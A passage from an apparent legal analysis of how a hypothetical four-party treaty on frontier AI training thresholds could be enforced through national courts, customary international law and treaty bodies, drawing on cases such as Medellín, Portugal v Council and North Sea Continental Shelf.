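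Foster concerned land that Spain had granted before it ceded Florida. Under an 1819 treaty, such grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm them, and Congress had not. Four years later, in another case on the same treaty, the Supreme Court changed its reading after lawyers showed it the Spanish text, which suggested that the treaty itself confirmed the grants.

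The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate and must review their convictions. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush declared in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision six to three.

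Everyone agreed that international law obliged the United States to carry out the review, but they disagreed about whether that obligation bound a Texas judge. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments in cases to which it is a party. The majority read this as a commitment to act later through the political branches. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority reasoned that treating the judgment as domestic law would have removed that option, which the president and Senate had always believed they had. It also held that the president could not turn the obligation into domestic law by himself, because making law is Congress's job. Texas executed Medellín that August.

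In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the majority was wrong to look for words about domestic effect in the treaty. Their absence proves nothing, because countries bring treaties into their law in different ways, and in Britain a treaty nearly always needs an act of Parliament. Sloss (2012), in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, similarly criticises courts for searching for a "fictitious intent" among treaty makers who probably never considered the matter. He would have courts look to the domestic rules that allocate power over implementation. This is fair criticism of how judges read old treaties, but it matters less for a new one, whose drafters know the test and can write that the clause applies directly in national courts.

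They would still need two thirds of the Senate to accept those words. Even then, a self-executing treaty does not automatically let anyone sue on it. The US Supreme Court noted in a footnote that courts presume a treaty creates no private rights or claims, even when it is federal law. Under the later-in-time rule, a newer federal statute would also override the treaty if it plainly contradicted it, but judges read an unclear statute, where they can, in a way that avoids a breach of international law.

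### Britain and China

Britain is the standard example of dualism. Ministers make treaties, and only Parliament makes law, so if judges applied treaties directly, ministers could change the law without Parliament. The House of Lords, then the highest court, followed this reasoning in 1989, when creditors of the International Tin Council sued its member states. Several governments had set up the council to stabilise the price of tin, and it had run out of money. The judges refused to enforce rights under a treaty that Parliament had not incorporated.

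Parliament can, however, give a treaty a great deal of force by statute. The European Communities Act 1972 required British judges to apply Community law ahead of other law, and in 1990 they suspended part of a later act of Parliament that kept Spanish-owned boats out of the British fishing fleet. Parliament could in theory do the same for an AI treaty. The treaty's authority would still come from the statute, which Parliament could repeal, as it repealed the 1972 act when Britain left the EU.

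China is harder to classify because its constitution sets out who concludes and ratifies treaties but contains no general rule on how they rank against statutes. Some laws set a rule for their own field. Those on civil procedure and shipping, for example, give treaties precedence in cases with a foreign element. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2002, judges in trade cases against the government apply Chinese law and use international agreements only to choose between reasonable readings of it.

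China's Foreign Relations Law, which took effect in July 2023, did not supply a general rule either. Under Article 30, the state performs its treaties in good faith, but treaties may not contravene the constitution. Under Article 31, the state takes "appropriate measures" to implement them, but implementation must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. If somebody asked a Chinese judge to apply an AI treaty against a laboratory that the government considered strategic, the judge would have a statutory reason to refuse.

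### The EU and the problem of reciprocity

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. The European Court of Justice ranks these agreements above ordinary EU legislation and below the EU's founding treaties. Under the example agreement, the court would act as the domestic court of one party, with no authority over the other three. It would have the final say inside the EU on whether the agreement had direct effect. Article 94 of the Dutch constitution would probably add little, since the Netherlands would be bound as an EU member rather than as a separate party.

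The European Court of Justice has been much less willing to apply other treaties than the EU's own, and its judgment in *Portugal v Council* (1999) explains why. Portugal had voted against EU deals that opened the textile market to India and Pakistan. After losing the vote, it asked the Court to annul the decision approving them, arguing that the decision breached World Trade Organization rules. The Court refused to review whether EU measures complied with those rules, for two main reasons.

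The first was that WTO law leaves room for bargaining. A government that loses a dispute and cannot comply at once can offer temporary compensation. If judges set the offending law aside immediately, the government would lose that option.

The second was reciprocity. Some of the EU's most important trading partners had concluded that their judges need not apply WTO rules when reviewing domestic law. If European judges applied those rules, European governments would have less freedom to act than the governments they negotiate with.

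The Court had earlier given reciprocity less weight. In *Kupferberg* (1982), which concerned a free trade agreement with Portugal before it joined the Community, the Court said that a partner's courts could refuse to apply a treaty directly without this amounting to a lack of reciprocity. In *Portugal v Council* it distinguished such agreements, which created special ties with the Community or deliberately unequal obligations, from the WTO's "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements". The Yaoundé Conventions with former European colonies were an early example of agreements with unequal obligations. *Reciprocity and Direct Effect* (2025) examines them as the setting of one of the Court's first rulings on the subject.

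The example agreement would look more like the WTO, since all four parties would accept the same limits, each mainly because the others did. British judges would not apply it without a statute, and Chinese judges would be unlikely to apply it against their government's wishes. European judges would then have good grounds to refuse too.

The objection is more convincing for some rules than for others. Dutch judges did not need to know whether foreign courts were enforcing the tobacco treaty, because smoke-free cafés benefit Dutch customers either way. A tariff cut is different because a country makes it in exchange for access to another market. An AI threshold has elements of both, since a government might want to stop a dangerous training run on its own territory even if nobody else stopped theirs, but it would also worry about falling behind. The more an AI agreement resembles an arms control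 bargain, the harder it is to justify leaving enforcement to the judges of only one or two parties.

Under the judgment, the parties to a treaty can avoid this by agreeing what effect it has inside their legal systems. The European Court of Justice decides the question only if they have not. The court also made an exception for cases in which the EU meant to implement a particular WTO obligation, or referred expressly to specific WTO provisions. But governments have mostly used their freedom to limit the effect of treaties in their courts. The trade agreement that the EU and Britain signed in 2020, for example, generally prevents people from relying on it directly in either side's courts.

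### Where it works: arbitration and sales

The best evidence for this route comes from commercial law. More than 170 states, including the United States, China, Britain and every EU member, belong to the 1958 UN convention on foreign arbitral awards, usually called the New York Convention.

Suppose a Chinese buyer and an American seller arbitrate a dispute in Stockholm. The buyer loses and won't pay, but it has money in Singapore. The seller can take the award to a Singaporean court, which must enforce it and may not reconsider who was right. Article V of the New York Convention lists the only grounds for refusal. They include an invalid arbitration agreement, a failure to notify the losing side, arbitrators who exceeded their mandate, an award that a court in the country of arbitration has annulled, and a conflict with the enforcing country's public policy.

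No international court supervises how national courts apply the convention. In many countries, courts apply it through a statute rather than directly. In Medellín, the US Supreme Court cited the American statute as proof that Congress knows how to give international obligations domestic force when it wants to.

Nobody collects every national judgment, so there is no complete record of the results. Specialists who work from published cases usually estimate that courts enforce about nine in ten of the awards that come before them. China has an unusual rule that a lower court wanting to refuse a foreign award must report the case upwards, and only the Supreme People's Court can approve the refusal. This partly substitutes for a common interpreter, but only within China.

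Judges still disagree on important points. French courts will enforce an award that a court in the country of arbitration has annulled, while many others will not. Dallah, a Saudi company, won an award of about $20 million against the government of Pakistan in a dispute over housing for pilgrims in Mecca. In November 2010 the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce the award because, under French law, Pakistan's government had never been a party to the arbitration agreement. Three months later the Paris Court of Appeal, applying its own law, found that it had been, and no court had the authority to resolve the conflict.

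The United Nations' 1980 convention on the international sale of goods (CISG) goes further because it supplies the law itself. Nearly 100 states have joined, including the United States, China and most EU members, though Britain has long stayed out. The convention governs sales between businesses in different member states unless the contract excludes it, and American courts apply it as a self-executing treaty. Article 7 requires judges interpreting the convention to consider its international character and the need for uniformity.

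Some national courts consider foreign rulings when they apply a shared treaty. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about New Zealand mussels that a Swiss company had sold to a German buyer. The mussels contained more cadmium than German health guidelines recommended, but the court held that a foreign seller need not normally know the public health standards of the buyer's country. Four years later, a federal court in Louisiana considered this ruling in a dispute over Italian mammography equipment and upheld an arbitration award that had applied one of the exceptions to the German court's rule. The German judgment did not bind the Louisiana court and influenced the outcome only because it was persuasive.

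On other points, courts still follow domestic habits. A buyer must report defects within a "reasonable time", which some German courts have read as about a month and Austrian courts have often read as about two weeks. The United Nations trade law commission publishes summaries of national decisions to encourage consistent interpretation, but it cannot overrule any of them.

Both conventions succeed partly because the parties to a dispute have money at stake and governments seldom care who wins. Businesses can also opt out of the CISG, so many of those who would object to it aren't bound by it. Frontier AI has neither advantage. In Dallah, the defendant was a government, and judges in two friendly countries disagreed about whether the arbitration agreement bound it, which is perhaps a warning for an AI treaty.

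### Two out of three

The American law professor Richard Stith made an argument that, if correct, would set a logical limit to this approach. In letters from 2000, later published in *Can Treaty Law Be Supreme, Directly Effective, and Autonomous* (Stith and Weiler 2002), he claimed that treaty law can have any two of supremacy, direct effect and autonomy, but never all three. By autonomy he meant that only the treaty and other international sources count, so nobody needs to consult national law.

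Stith gave the example of a man who contracts to sell the Eiffel Tower, though he has no rights in it. A court that looks only at the contract can order him to pay damages for failing to deliver, and can transfer whatever rights he had in the tower. But it cannot make the buyer the owner without asking who owned the tower before the sale, which is a question of property law. Stith argued that, in the same way, a government cannot give a treaty powers that its own constitution never gave the government.

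Weiler, whose history of the European Court appears in the previous section, answered with an imaginary customs treaty. Its text declares it supreme, directly effective and autonomous, and each state certifies on joining that it has removed every constitutional obstacle. Weiler asked why such a treaty would lack any of these three qualities. Stith replied that declaring an obstacle gone does not remove it. If a state's constitution reserves tariffs to the provinces, a judge must take that into account, and the treaty is then no longer autonomous.

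Weiler agreed, but pointed out that the argument also covers treaties that claim only direct effect, because a national judge always depends on national law for the authority to apply a treaty. If consulting national law destroys autonomy, then no treaty is autonomous in a national court, and the choice of two out of three disappears as well. He suggested that Stith drop the formula and say instead that autonomy is never truly possible in a national court. Stith largely agreed, although he still preferred more autonomy and less direct effect or supremacy.

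Weiler had the better argument, and the Dutch case fits it well. The tobacco treaty had direct effect and supremacy because Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution gave it both. A treaty can therefore have two of the five constitution-like properties without an international court, but each country sets the terms and can change them. Amending the Dutch constitution takes an election and a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which is a fairly strong guarantee, while Britain can change its terms with an ordinary act of Parliament.

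### Requiring each state to legislate

A treaty can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring each party to pass its own law. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to its nationals abroad. It must also set up a national authority and tell the convention's organisation in The Hague what it has done. The Council of Europe's convention on AI likewise requires its parties to adopt measures that give effect to it.

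A judge then applies a national statute and need not decide whether the treaty is self-executing. This works equally well in monist and dualist countries, and it partly answers the reciprocity objection because every party must make the same change. But dozens of states still had incomplete legislation decades after the convention took effect.

National laws can also depart from the treaty. The American act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it stops inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The convention gives no party a general right to do either.

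Courts can narrow the statute further, as the US Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014). After learning that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law's definition of a chemical weapon plainly seemed to cover what she had used.

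All nine justices sided with Bond. Six held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to turn a local assault into a federal chemical weapons crime. The other three thought the statute did cover her but was unconstitutional as applied to her. Two of them would also have limited a 1920 precedent under which Congress can pass laws to implement a treaty even where it otherwise lacks the power.

*Bond* would be less of a problem for an AI statute, because a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses chips from several states is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The greater worry is that each party's judges would read their own statute with domestic concerns in mind, as the American judges did in *Bond*.

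### The example agreement in court

Clause 1, the ban on unlicensed training runs above 10^26 FLOP, is the best candidate for direct effect. It sets a numerical threshold, and its wording restricts what "no one" may do rather than what "each party" must do, so a judge could in principle order a company to stop. But the clause depends on an office that issues licences, which no judge can create, and American courts generally assume that a treaty cannot create a crime without a statute.

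The other two clauses are weaker. Both begin with "each party". Dutch judges found a clause of this type precise enough in the tobacco case, but an American judge would probably read it as a promise between governments. Clause 2 would require owners to let inspectors into private data centres, but the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches also covers businesses. Clause 3 sets a 72-hour deadline for "serious" incidents without making clear what counts as serious, and a government can meet the deadline only if the law already requires laboratories to report to it.

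| Party | What would bind a company to Clause 1 | What could later override it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate approval of a self-executing text, or an act of Congress | A later act of Congress |
| China | A national law or regulation | Later legislation, or the security exception in the 2023 law |
| EU | An EU regulation, or a treaty clause agreeing on direct effect | Withdrawal, since ordinary EU laws rank below the treaty |
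| United Kingdom | An act of Parliament | A later act of Parliament |

Someone would then have to sue. An American plaintiff must have personally suffered a concrete injury, so a campaign group like Clean Air Nederland would probably fail, while a rival laboratory that had lost business might succeed. But the laboratory might choose not to sue if it hoped to break the same rule later. A statute could make a successful suit more likely by rewarding informants, as the US False Claims Act already does by giving people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. An employee who knew the true size of a training run would be a far better witness than a competitor guessing from outside.

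Secrecy would be a serious obstacle. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers and human rights groups who objected to a surveillance programme because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their own communications. Someone who suspected a secret training run would have a similar difficulty. If the run was a military project, the government could also withhold the evidence as a state secret. British courts can examine such evidence in closed hearings, but the claimant and the claimant's own lawyers do not see it.

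Even when they have the evidence, judges tend to defer to governments on national security. American courts give "great weight" to the executive's reading of a treaty, and in Medellín the US Supreme Court counted the executive's consistent view as a reason to deny direct effect. A president who wanted to exempt a defence laboratory would therefore start with an advantage in court, although a precise statute would reduce it.

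The last condition is judicial independence, on which the four parties differ most. American, British and European judges do sometimes rule against their governments on matters the government considers vital. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Their handling of foreign arbitration awards suggests they can be reliable in commercial cases, but that is little reason to expect them to stop a state-backed training run.

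The parties could make the treaty take effect only after all four had passed matching laws, which would at least prevent any of them from being bound before the others. But an American company could still challenge its government's licensing decisions before independent judges, while a foreign government would have no comparable assurance about how Beijing applied its law to its own laboratories. The US Senate would probably raise this difference before voting.

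## How a treaty rule becomes customary law that binds outsiders

National courts can give a treaty force inside the states that joined it, but they cannot extend it to a state that stayed out, such as one that hosted an American laboratory's largest training runs. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty rule to bind an outside state if the rule has also become customary international law.

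Customary law can form without signatures or a supranational court, and it can outlast a treaty. Under Article 43, a state that withdraws from a treaty keeps any duty it also has under international law independently of that treaty. Custom could therefore bind states that never joined an AI agreement and make its rules slightly harder to escape by withdrawing, but only if those rules are of a kind that can become custom.

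### Practice and acceptance as law

The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are the usual guide to whether a customary rule exists and what it contains. As Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* (2018) explains, Conclusion 2 confirms that a customary rule requires both a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (opinio juris).

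Practice covers what governments do, what they officially say, and sometimes what they refrain from doing. Opinio juris, the belief that the law requires a practice, separates law from habit. Governments nearly always roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but nobody thinks the law requires it. They also refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors, which they believe the law forbids.

Inaction is hard to interpret as evidence of a customary rule. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that states in Turkey's position did not normally prosecute. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, ruled in 1927 that this restraint could prove a customary rule only if states had felt obliged to hold back. By the same reasoning, the fact that most countries have never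 trained a frontier AI model is weak evidence of a rule against it, because most of them could not afford to.

National judges can apply custom, though they usually give it less force than treaties. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the US Supreme Court relied on custom to compensate the owners of two Cuban fishing boats that the American navy had seized, but said that judges turn to custom where no treaty, statute or executive act controls the matter. Dutch judges, who set statutes aside for the tobacco treaty, are not allowed to do so for an unwritten rule. Germany is an exception, since its constitution ranks the general rules of international law above statutes. In most countries, custom would therefore add little direct effect or supremacy to an AI agreement.

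### How a treaty can lead to custom

Under the commission's Conclusion 11, a treaty rule can match a customary one for any of three reasons. First, the treaty may have codified a rule that already bound all states, as the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations largely did for the protection of ambassadors. Second, it may have crystallised a rule that was still forming, as negotiations brought states' positions together. The exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing and drilling out to 200 nautical miles, developed this way. The ICJ treated it as custom in 1985, nine years before the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect.

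The treaty may instead have created a new rule. In 1946, the international tribunal at Nuremberg found that the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare went beyond existing law when they were adopted, but that by 1939 all "civilized nations" recognised them as binding. That change took about thirty years, a period that included the First World War.

An agreement on frontier AI would have to create new custom, because states have no general practice of licensing training runs that it could codify. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26, as was the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. The EU and California laws require documentation and safety measures above their thresholds, but neither requires a company to get a licence before it starts training.

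### The North Sea test

The leading case on how a treaty generates custom is *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed about how to divide the seabed. Under Article 6 of a 1958 convention, neighbours who could not agree were to draw a line equally distant from both coasts, unless special circumstances justified another boundary. Germany's coast curves inwards, so this method would have narrowed its share. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Article 6 bound Germany anyway, as custom.

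The ICJ disagreed by eleven votes to six. It first required the rule to be "of a fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could serve as a general rule of law for everyone. Article 6 was a poor candidate because it applied only if negotiations failed, its exception for special circumstances was vague, and states could join the convention while opting out of the article.

The judges also thought that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough on its own to make a rule general, provided the parties included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. The 1958 convention had a respectable number of parties, but not enough.

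The judges' remaining condition was that state practice, even over a short period, had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and show that states recognised a legal duty. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. More than half of the states involved were parties to the convention or soon would be, so they were presumably just applying it. The others might have chosen the method because it suited them. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands went back to negotiating, and in 1971 Germany got considerably more seabed than equidistance would have given it.

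The court did not define "specially affected". The commission's 2018 commentary describes specially affected states as those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and warns that the term does not refer to power. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, goes further and argues that the doctrine can give the Global South more say and counteract law made by dominant states. Applied to AI, this approach could count countries harmed by an AI accident as well as those that train the models. That seems fair, but the United States and China would still be among the states whose practice matters.

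### Baxter's paradox

Richard Baxter, later an ICJ judge, pointed out in his 1970 lectures *Treaties and Custom* that when parties to a treaty follow it, their conduct may show only that they keep their treaty promises. The best evidence of custom therefore comes from states outside the treaty, but their number shrinks as more states join. A nearly universal treaty may leave almost no outside practice to examine.

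The ICJ more or less avoided the paradox in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the case over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction with an exception that kept the judges from applying the UN Charter. In June 1986 they instead applied a customary ban on the use of force, which they held had survived alongside the Charter's own ban. Nearly every state was a UN member, so there was little practice by non-members. The judges relied heavily on what governments had said, including their support for General Assembly resolutions.

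They also explained why a customary rule can survive violations. If other states treat a violation as a breach, or the violator defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule, either response confirms that the rule exists.

Critics have reasonably complained that the court examined statements more carefully than conduct. Still, the ruling showed that custom can bind a state even when the court cannot apply the treaty. But an international court had to establish this against the United States, which had stopped taking part in the case and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

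The example agreement's small membership would be a bigger problem than Baxter's paradox. The 27 EU members, the United States, China and the United Kingdom make 30 states, which leaves more than 160 outside. Few of those could train a frontier model, so their restraint would prove little, as in the *Lotus* case. The useful evidence would be how the few outsiders with large data centres behaved and how the parties treated them. If the parties told such a country that the law required it to license training runs, and it agreed, that would be much stronger evidence than decades of inactivity elsewhere.

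### Persistent objectors

Custom generally binds every state, but a state can escape a new rule by objecting while the rule is forming. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15, the state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. Some members of the Commission thought that this conclusion dealt with how custom forms rather than how to identify it.

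The usual example is Norway, which had long measured its waters from straight lines drawn across its fjords and islands. Britain argued that no closing line across a bay could be longer than ten nautical miles. The ICJ found in 1951 that the ten-mile limit was not a general rule, and that Norway would have been exempt in any case because it had always opposed applying the limit to its coast.

A government must follow developments closely to use this exemption, because a late objection does not count. Silence can also count as acceptance when a state knew of a practice and had reason to respond. Smaller countries with few international lawyers are therefore more likely to be bound than the United States or China, which have large legal departments and object often.

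A peremptory norm binds even states that object to it. A norm becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it and accepts that no state may depart from it. The International Law Commission's 2022 list contains eight examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. The list includes no rule on nuclear weapons, although they have existed for eighty years, so a peremptory norm against unlicensed AI training is a very distant prospect.

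### The sea, the bomb and nuclear tests

The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it treats most of the convention as law. In March 1983 President Reagan announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation and overflight. The United States claimed an exclusive economic zone the same day and extended its territorial sea from three to twelve nautical miles in 1988. These rules suited the United States because it had a large navy and long coastlines.

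The United States accepted the convention's rules of conduct but rejected the part that puts deep seabed mining under an international licensing authority in Jamaica. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for such mining, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. China objected that this would violate international law.

Nuclear weapons show what happens when the specially affected states oppose a rule. When the ICJ gave its 1996 advisory opinion on their legality, nobody had used one in war for half a century. Many states argued that this reflected a legal ban. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons and had never needed to. The court found states too divided for it to identify any opinio juris, and concluded that customary law contained no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. It held,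 on the president's casting vote, that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake.

In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France immediately said that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement the next year. More than seventy states now belong to the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

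Nuclear testing lies somewhere between these cases. The 1996 test-ban treaty is not in force, yet between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. The practice is therefore extensive and nearly uniform among the states that matter most. But the nuclear powers usually describe their restraint as a voluntary moratorium, which leaves them the option of ending it, so the practice lacks opinio juris even if it lasts for decades. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests to resume on an equal basis with other countries, though his energy secretary said this would not involve nuclear explosions.

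### Custom without the wait

In 1965 the international lawyer Bin Cheng, writing about outer space, suggested that custom could form almost at once. Satellites had passed over foreign territory since 1957 with hardly any protest, and in 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that all states were free to explore space and none could claim it. Cheng argued that the one essential element of custom is opinio juris, the belief that a rule is law, and that practice is only evidence of it. If all states sincerely shared that belief, long practice was unnecessary. A General Assembly resolution could record their agreement, though it could not create the law by itself.

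The commission rejected this view in 2018. It sets no minimum period, but it requires actual practice and states that "instant custom" does not exist. Even if Cheng was right, his example depended on unusual agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then launching satellites. Both wanted the rules, and they still put most of them into a treaty in 1967.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The United States proposed it and China co-sponsored it, so its support was broad enough for Cheng's argument. But the text mostly encourages states to act and creates no duty to license or limit AI training.

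### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

Some lawyers look for an AI rule in existing custom. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. In 1949 the ICJ found Albania liable for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

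In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ gave this duty a much larger role. The court confirmed that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, including states outside the climate treaties. The duty concerns conduct and, as Columbia Law School notes, does not generally require a particular result. A state fulfils it by acting with due diligence, for example by regulating private companies, assessing risks and cooperating with other countries.

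According to the opinion, a state outside the climate treaties may be able to meet its customary duty by cooperating as the parties do. If it doesn't, it has the full burden of showing that its own policies are adequate. If a similar duty covered AI, the example agreement could become a benchmark. A fifth country that hosted an unlicensed training run would then have to explain why its safeguards were as good, even though it had never signed the agreement, but it would not have to copy the licence system.

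It is uncertain whether the duty extends that far. The climate opinion dealt with environmental harm. Governments had already approved long scientific reports on that harm, and nearly every state belonged to a treaty on it. The closest precedent for AI is harm through computer networks. In 2021 the United States and Britain both said that they did not see enough state practice to establish a general customary duty of due diligence in that area, while France, Germany and the Netherlands accept one. The parties to the example agreement therefore start from opposing positions. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* notes that states sometimes accept that a rule exists "but its precise content is disputed". A duty to prevent harm from AI is perhaps, at most, a rule of this kind.

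### What lawyers claim for AI

An article in Just Security argues that custom, treaties and general principles already apply when states use AI. This is fairly uncontroversial, since an attack on a neighbour's power stations is still an attack if a government uses an AI system to carry it out. Another Just Security article goes further, saying that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow the development of AI agents on their territory.

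Luo (2026) considers how a state might carry out such a duty. Companies that rent out computing power can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access, so governments could regulate them according to how severe and likely the harm is. Luo does not claim that these companies have their own duties under international law, and the proposal concerns state duties only "where applicable". The proposal gives a government that accepts the duty a practical way to fulfil it, but it would not persuade one that denies the duty.

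*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a bolder argument that does not depend on custom. It accepts that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argues that the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is irreversible, is a general principle of law. General principles are a separate source of international law and bind all states. The paper concludes that this principle, combined with the right to life in human rights law, already obliges governments to regulate AI.

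Both steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact legal scope, and the United States has long resisted treating precaution as a binding rule. The right to life is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, although the right also has a strong claim to be customary law. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate in some way, so a government could say it had weighed the risk and decided voluntary testing was enough.

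Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose research covers AI and customary law, finds that common principles are emerging. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, these are fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy, and they mostly apply existing human rights requirements to AI. Such principles could become custom, or may partly be custom already, because they are general enough for many countries to adopt. But their generality also limits their use. For example, a training run of 10^27 FLOP could be carried out in secret without violating anyone's privacy.

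The consequences of a breach are also unclear. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that lawyers have not adequately worked out who is responsible for AI harm that crosses borders, who should pay and how. A customary duty of care would make these questions more urgent but would not answer them.

### The example agreement as custom

Under Clause 1, "no one" may exceed 10^26 FLOP without a licence, which at least has the form of a general rule. The main obstacle to its becoming custom is the number. Custom can produce a number, as it did with the twelve-mile territorial sea, but conferences in 1930, 1958 and 1960 failed to agree on a width before the 1982 convention settled it. Better algorithms could also make a compute threshold obsolete, whereas a distance at sea stays meaningful for centuries. States would then have to build up a new practice around another figure, which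 might well be out of date by the time they had done so. At most, custom might come to require some form of government control over the most dangerous training.

Clause 2 has almost no chance of becoming custom. It obliges only "each party" to admit inspectors, and the default rule is that no state may send officials into another without its consent. Nuclear inspectors rely on safeguards agreements with the countries they visit or, in rare cases, on an order from the Security Council. An outside state could sincerely accept that dangerous training needs supervision and still refuse to admit inspectors. Custom also wouldn't provide the money, staff or laboratories that inspections require.

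Clause 3, on reporting serious incidents, is more promising because it resembles a duty that states already recognise. Albania had to warn the ships about the mines, and the commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm call on states to notify others of emergencies "without delay". But after the Soviet Union was slow to report the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments negotiated a notification treaty within months, which suggests they did not want to rely on custom alone. A customary version of Clause 3 would probably require a warning when serious harm threatened another country. It would not require a report within 72 hours of every incident, including those a laboratory had contained.

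If the United States or China stayed outside the agreement, even these modest versions would be in doubt. The two countries host most of the companies that train frontier models, so without their participation the practice would be neither representative nor virtually uniform. Secrecy would add to the doubt, because conduct that other states do not know about can hardly contribute to custom. If a rule formed anyway, the country that stayed outside could claim exemption as a persistent objector, and no international court could test the claim unless that country agreed to appear.

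If the United States and China both joined and told other states that the rule bound everyone, it would be much more likely to become custom. It could then bind a smaller state that wanted to attract laboratories and had not objected in time. But the two countries could also declare, as the nuclear powers did in 2017 and 2018, that they did not accept the treaty as a source of custom. Either one would then be free of the rule after withdrawing from the agreement.

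## How treaty bodies extend an agreement after signature

Many agreements set up a treaty body, such as a conference of the parties or a governing board, and let it interpret or revise the rules. An AI agreement could use one to update a figure such as 10^26 FLOP as algorithms improve. Customary law could not keep such a figure up to date, and negotiating a new treaty each time would be slower. A treaty body can also extend the parties' duties beyond the original text, and if it can decide by majority, it can bind parties that voted no.

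### Interpretation by later agreement

Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider what the parties have since agreed about its meaning. They can agree openly, such as in a joint decision, or show their agreement by how they apply the treaty, known as subsequent practice. Practice by only some of the parties can still inform interpretation under Article 32, but it carries less weight.

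The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) explain how to apply these rules. The parties need not sign anything, but they must share an understanding and know that they share it. Silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction. A decision by a conference of the parties qualifies if it expresses real agreement on interpretation, whatever procedure the conference used. But the commission presumes that parties mean to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend a treaty.

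The parties to the Paris Agreement changed the practical effect of its temperature goal without an amendment. The text commits them to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and their conferences in 2021 and 2023 emphasised the lower figure. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ treated those conference decisions as subsequent agreements, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains, and used 1.5°C as a legal benchmark for the parties' other duties. But 1.5°C was already in the text, whereas Clause 1 of the example agreement contains no figure below 10^26.

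The four parties would have more room to interpret the words around the number than the number itself. They could agree that a "training run" includes later fine-tuning, or that several linked runs count as one. Such an agreement would close a large loophole without new ratifications, as long as all four accepted it.

### When one party disagrees

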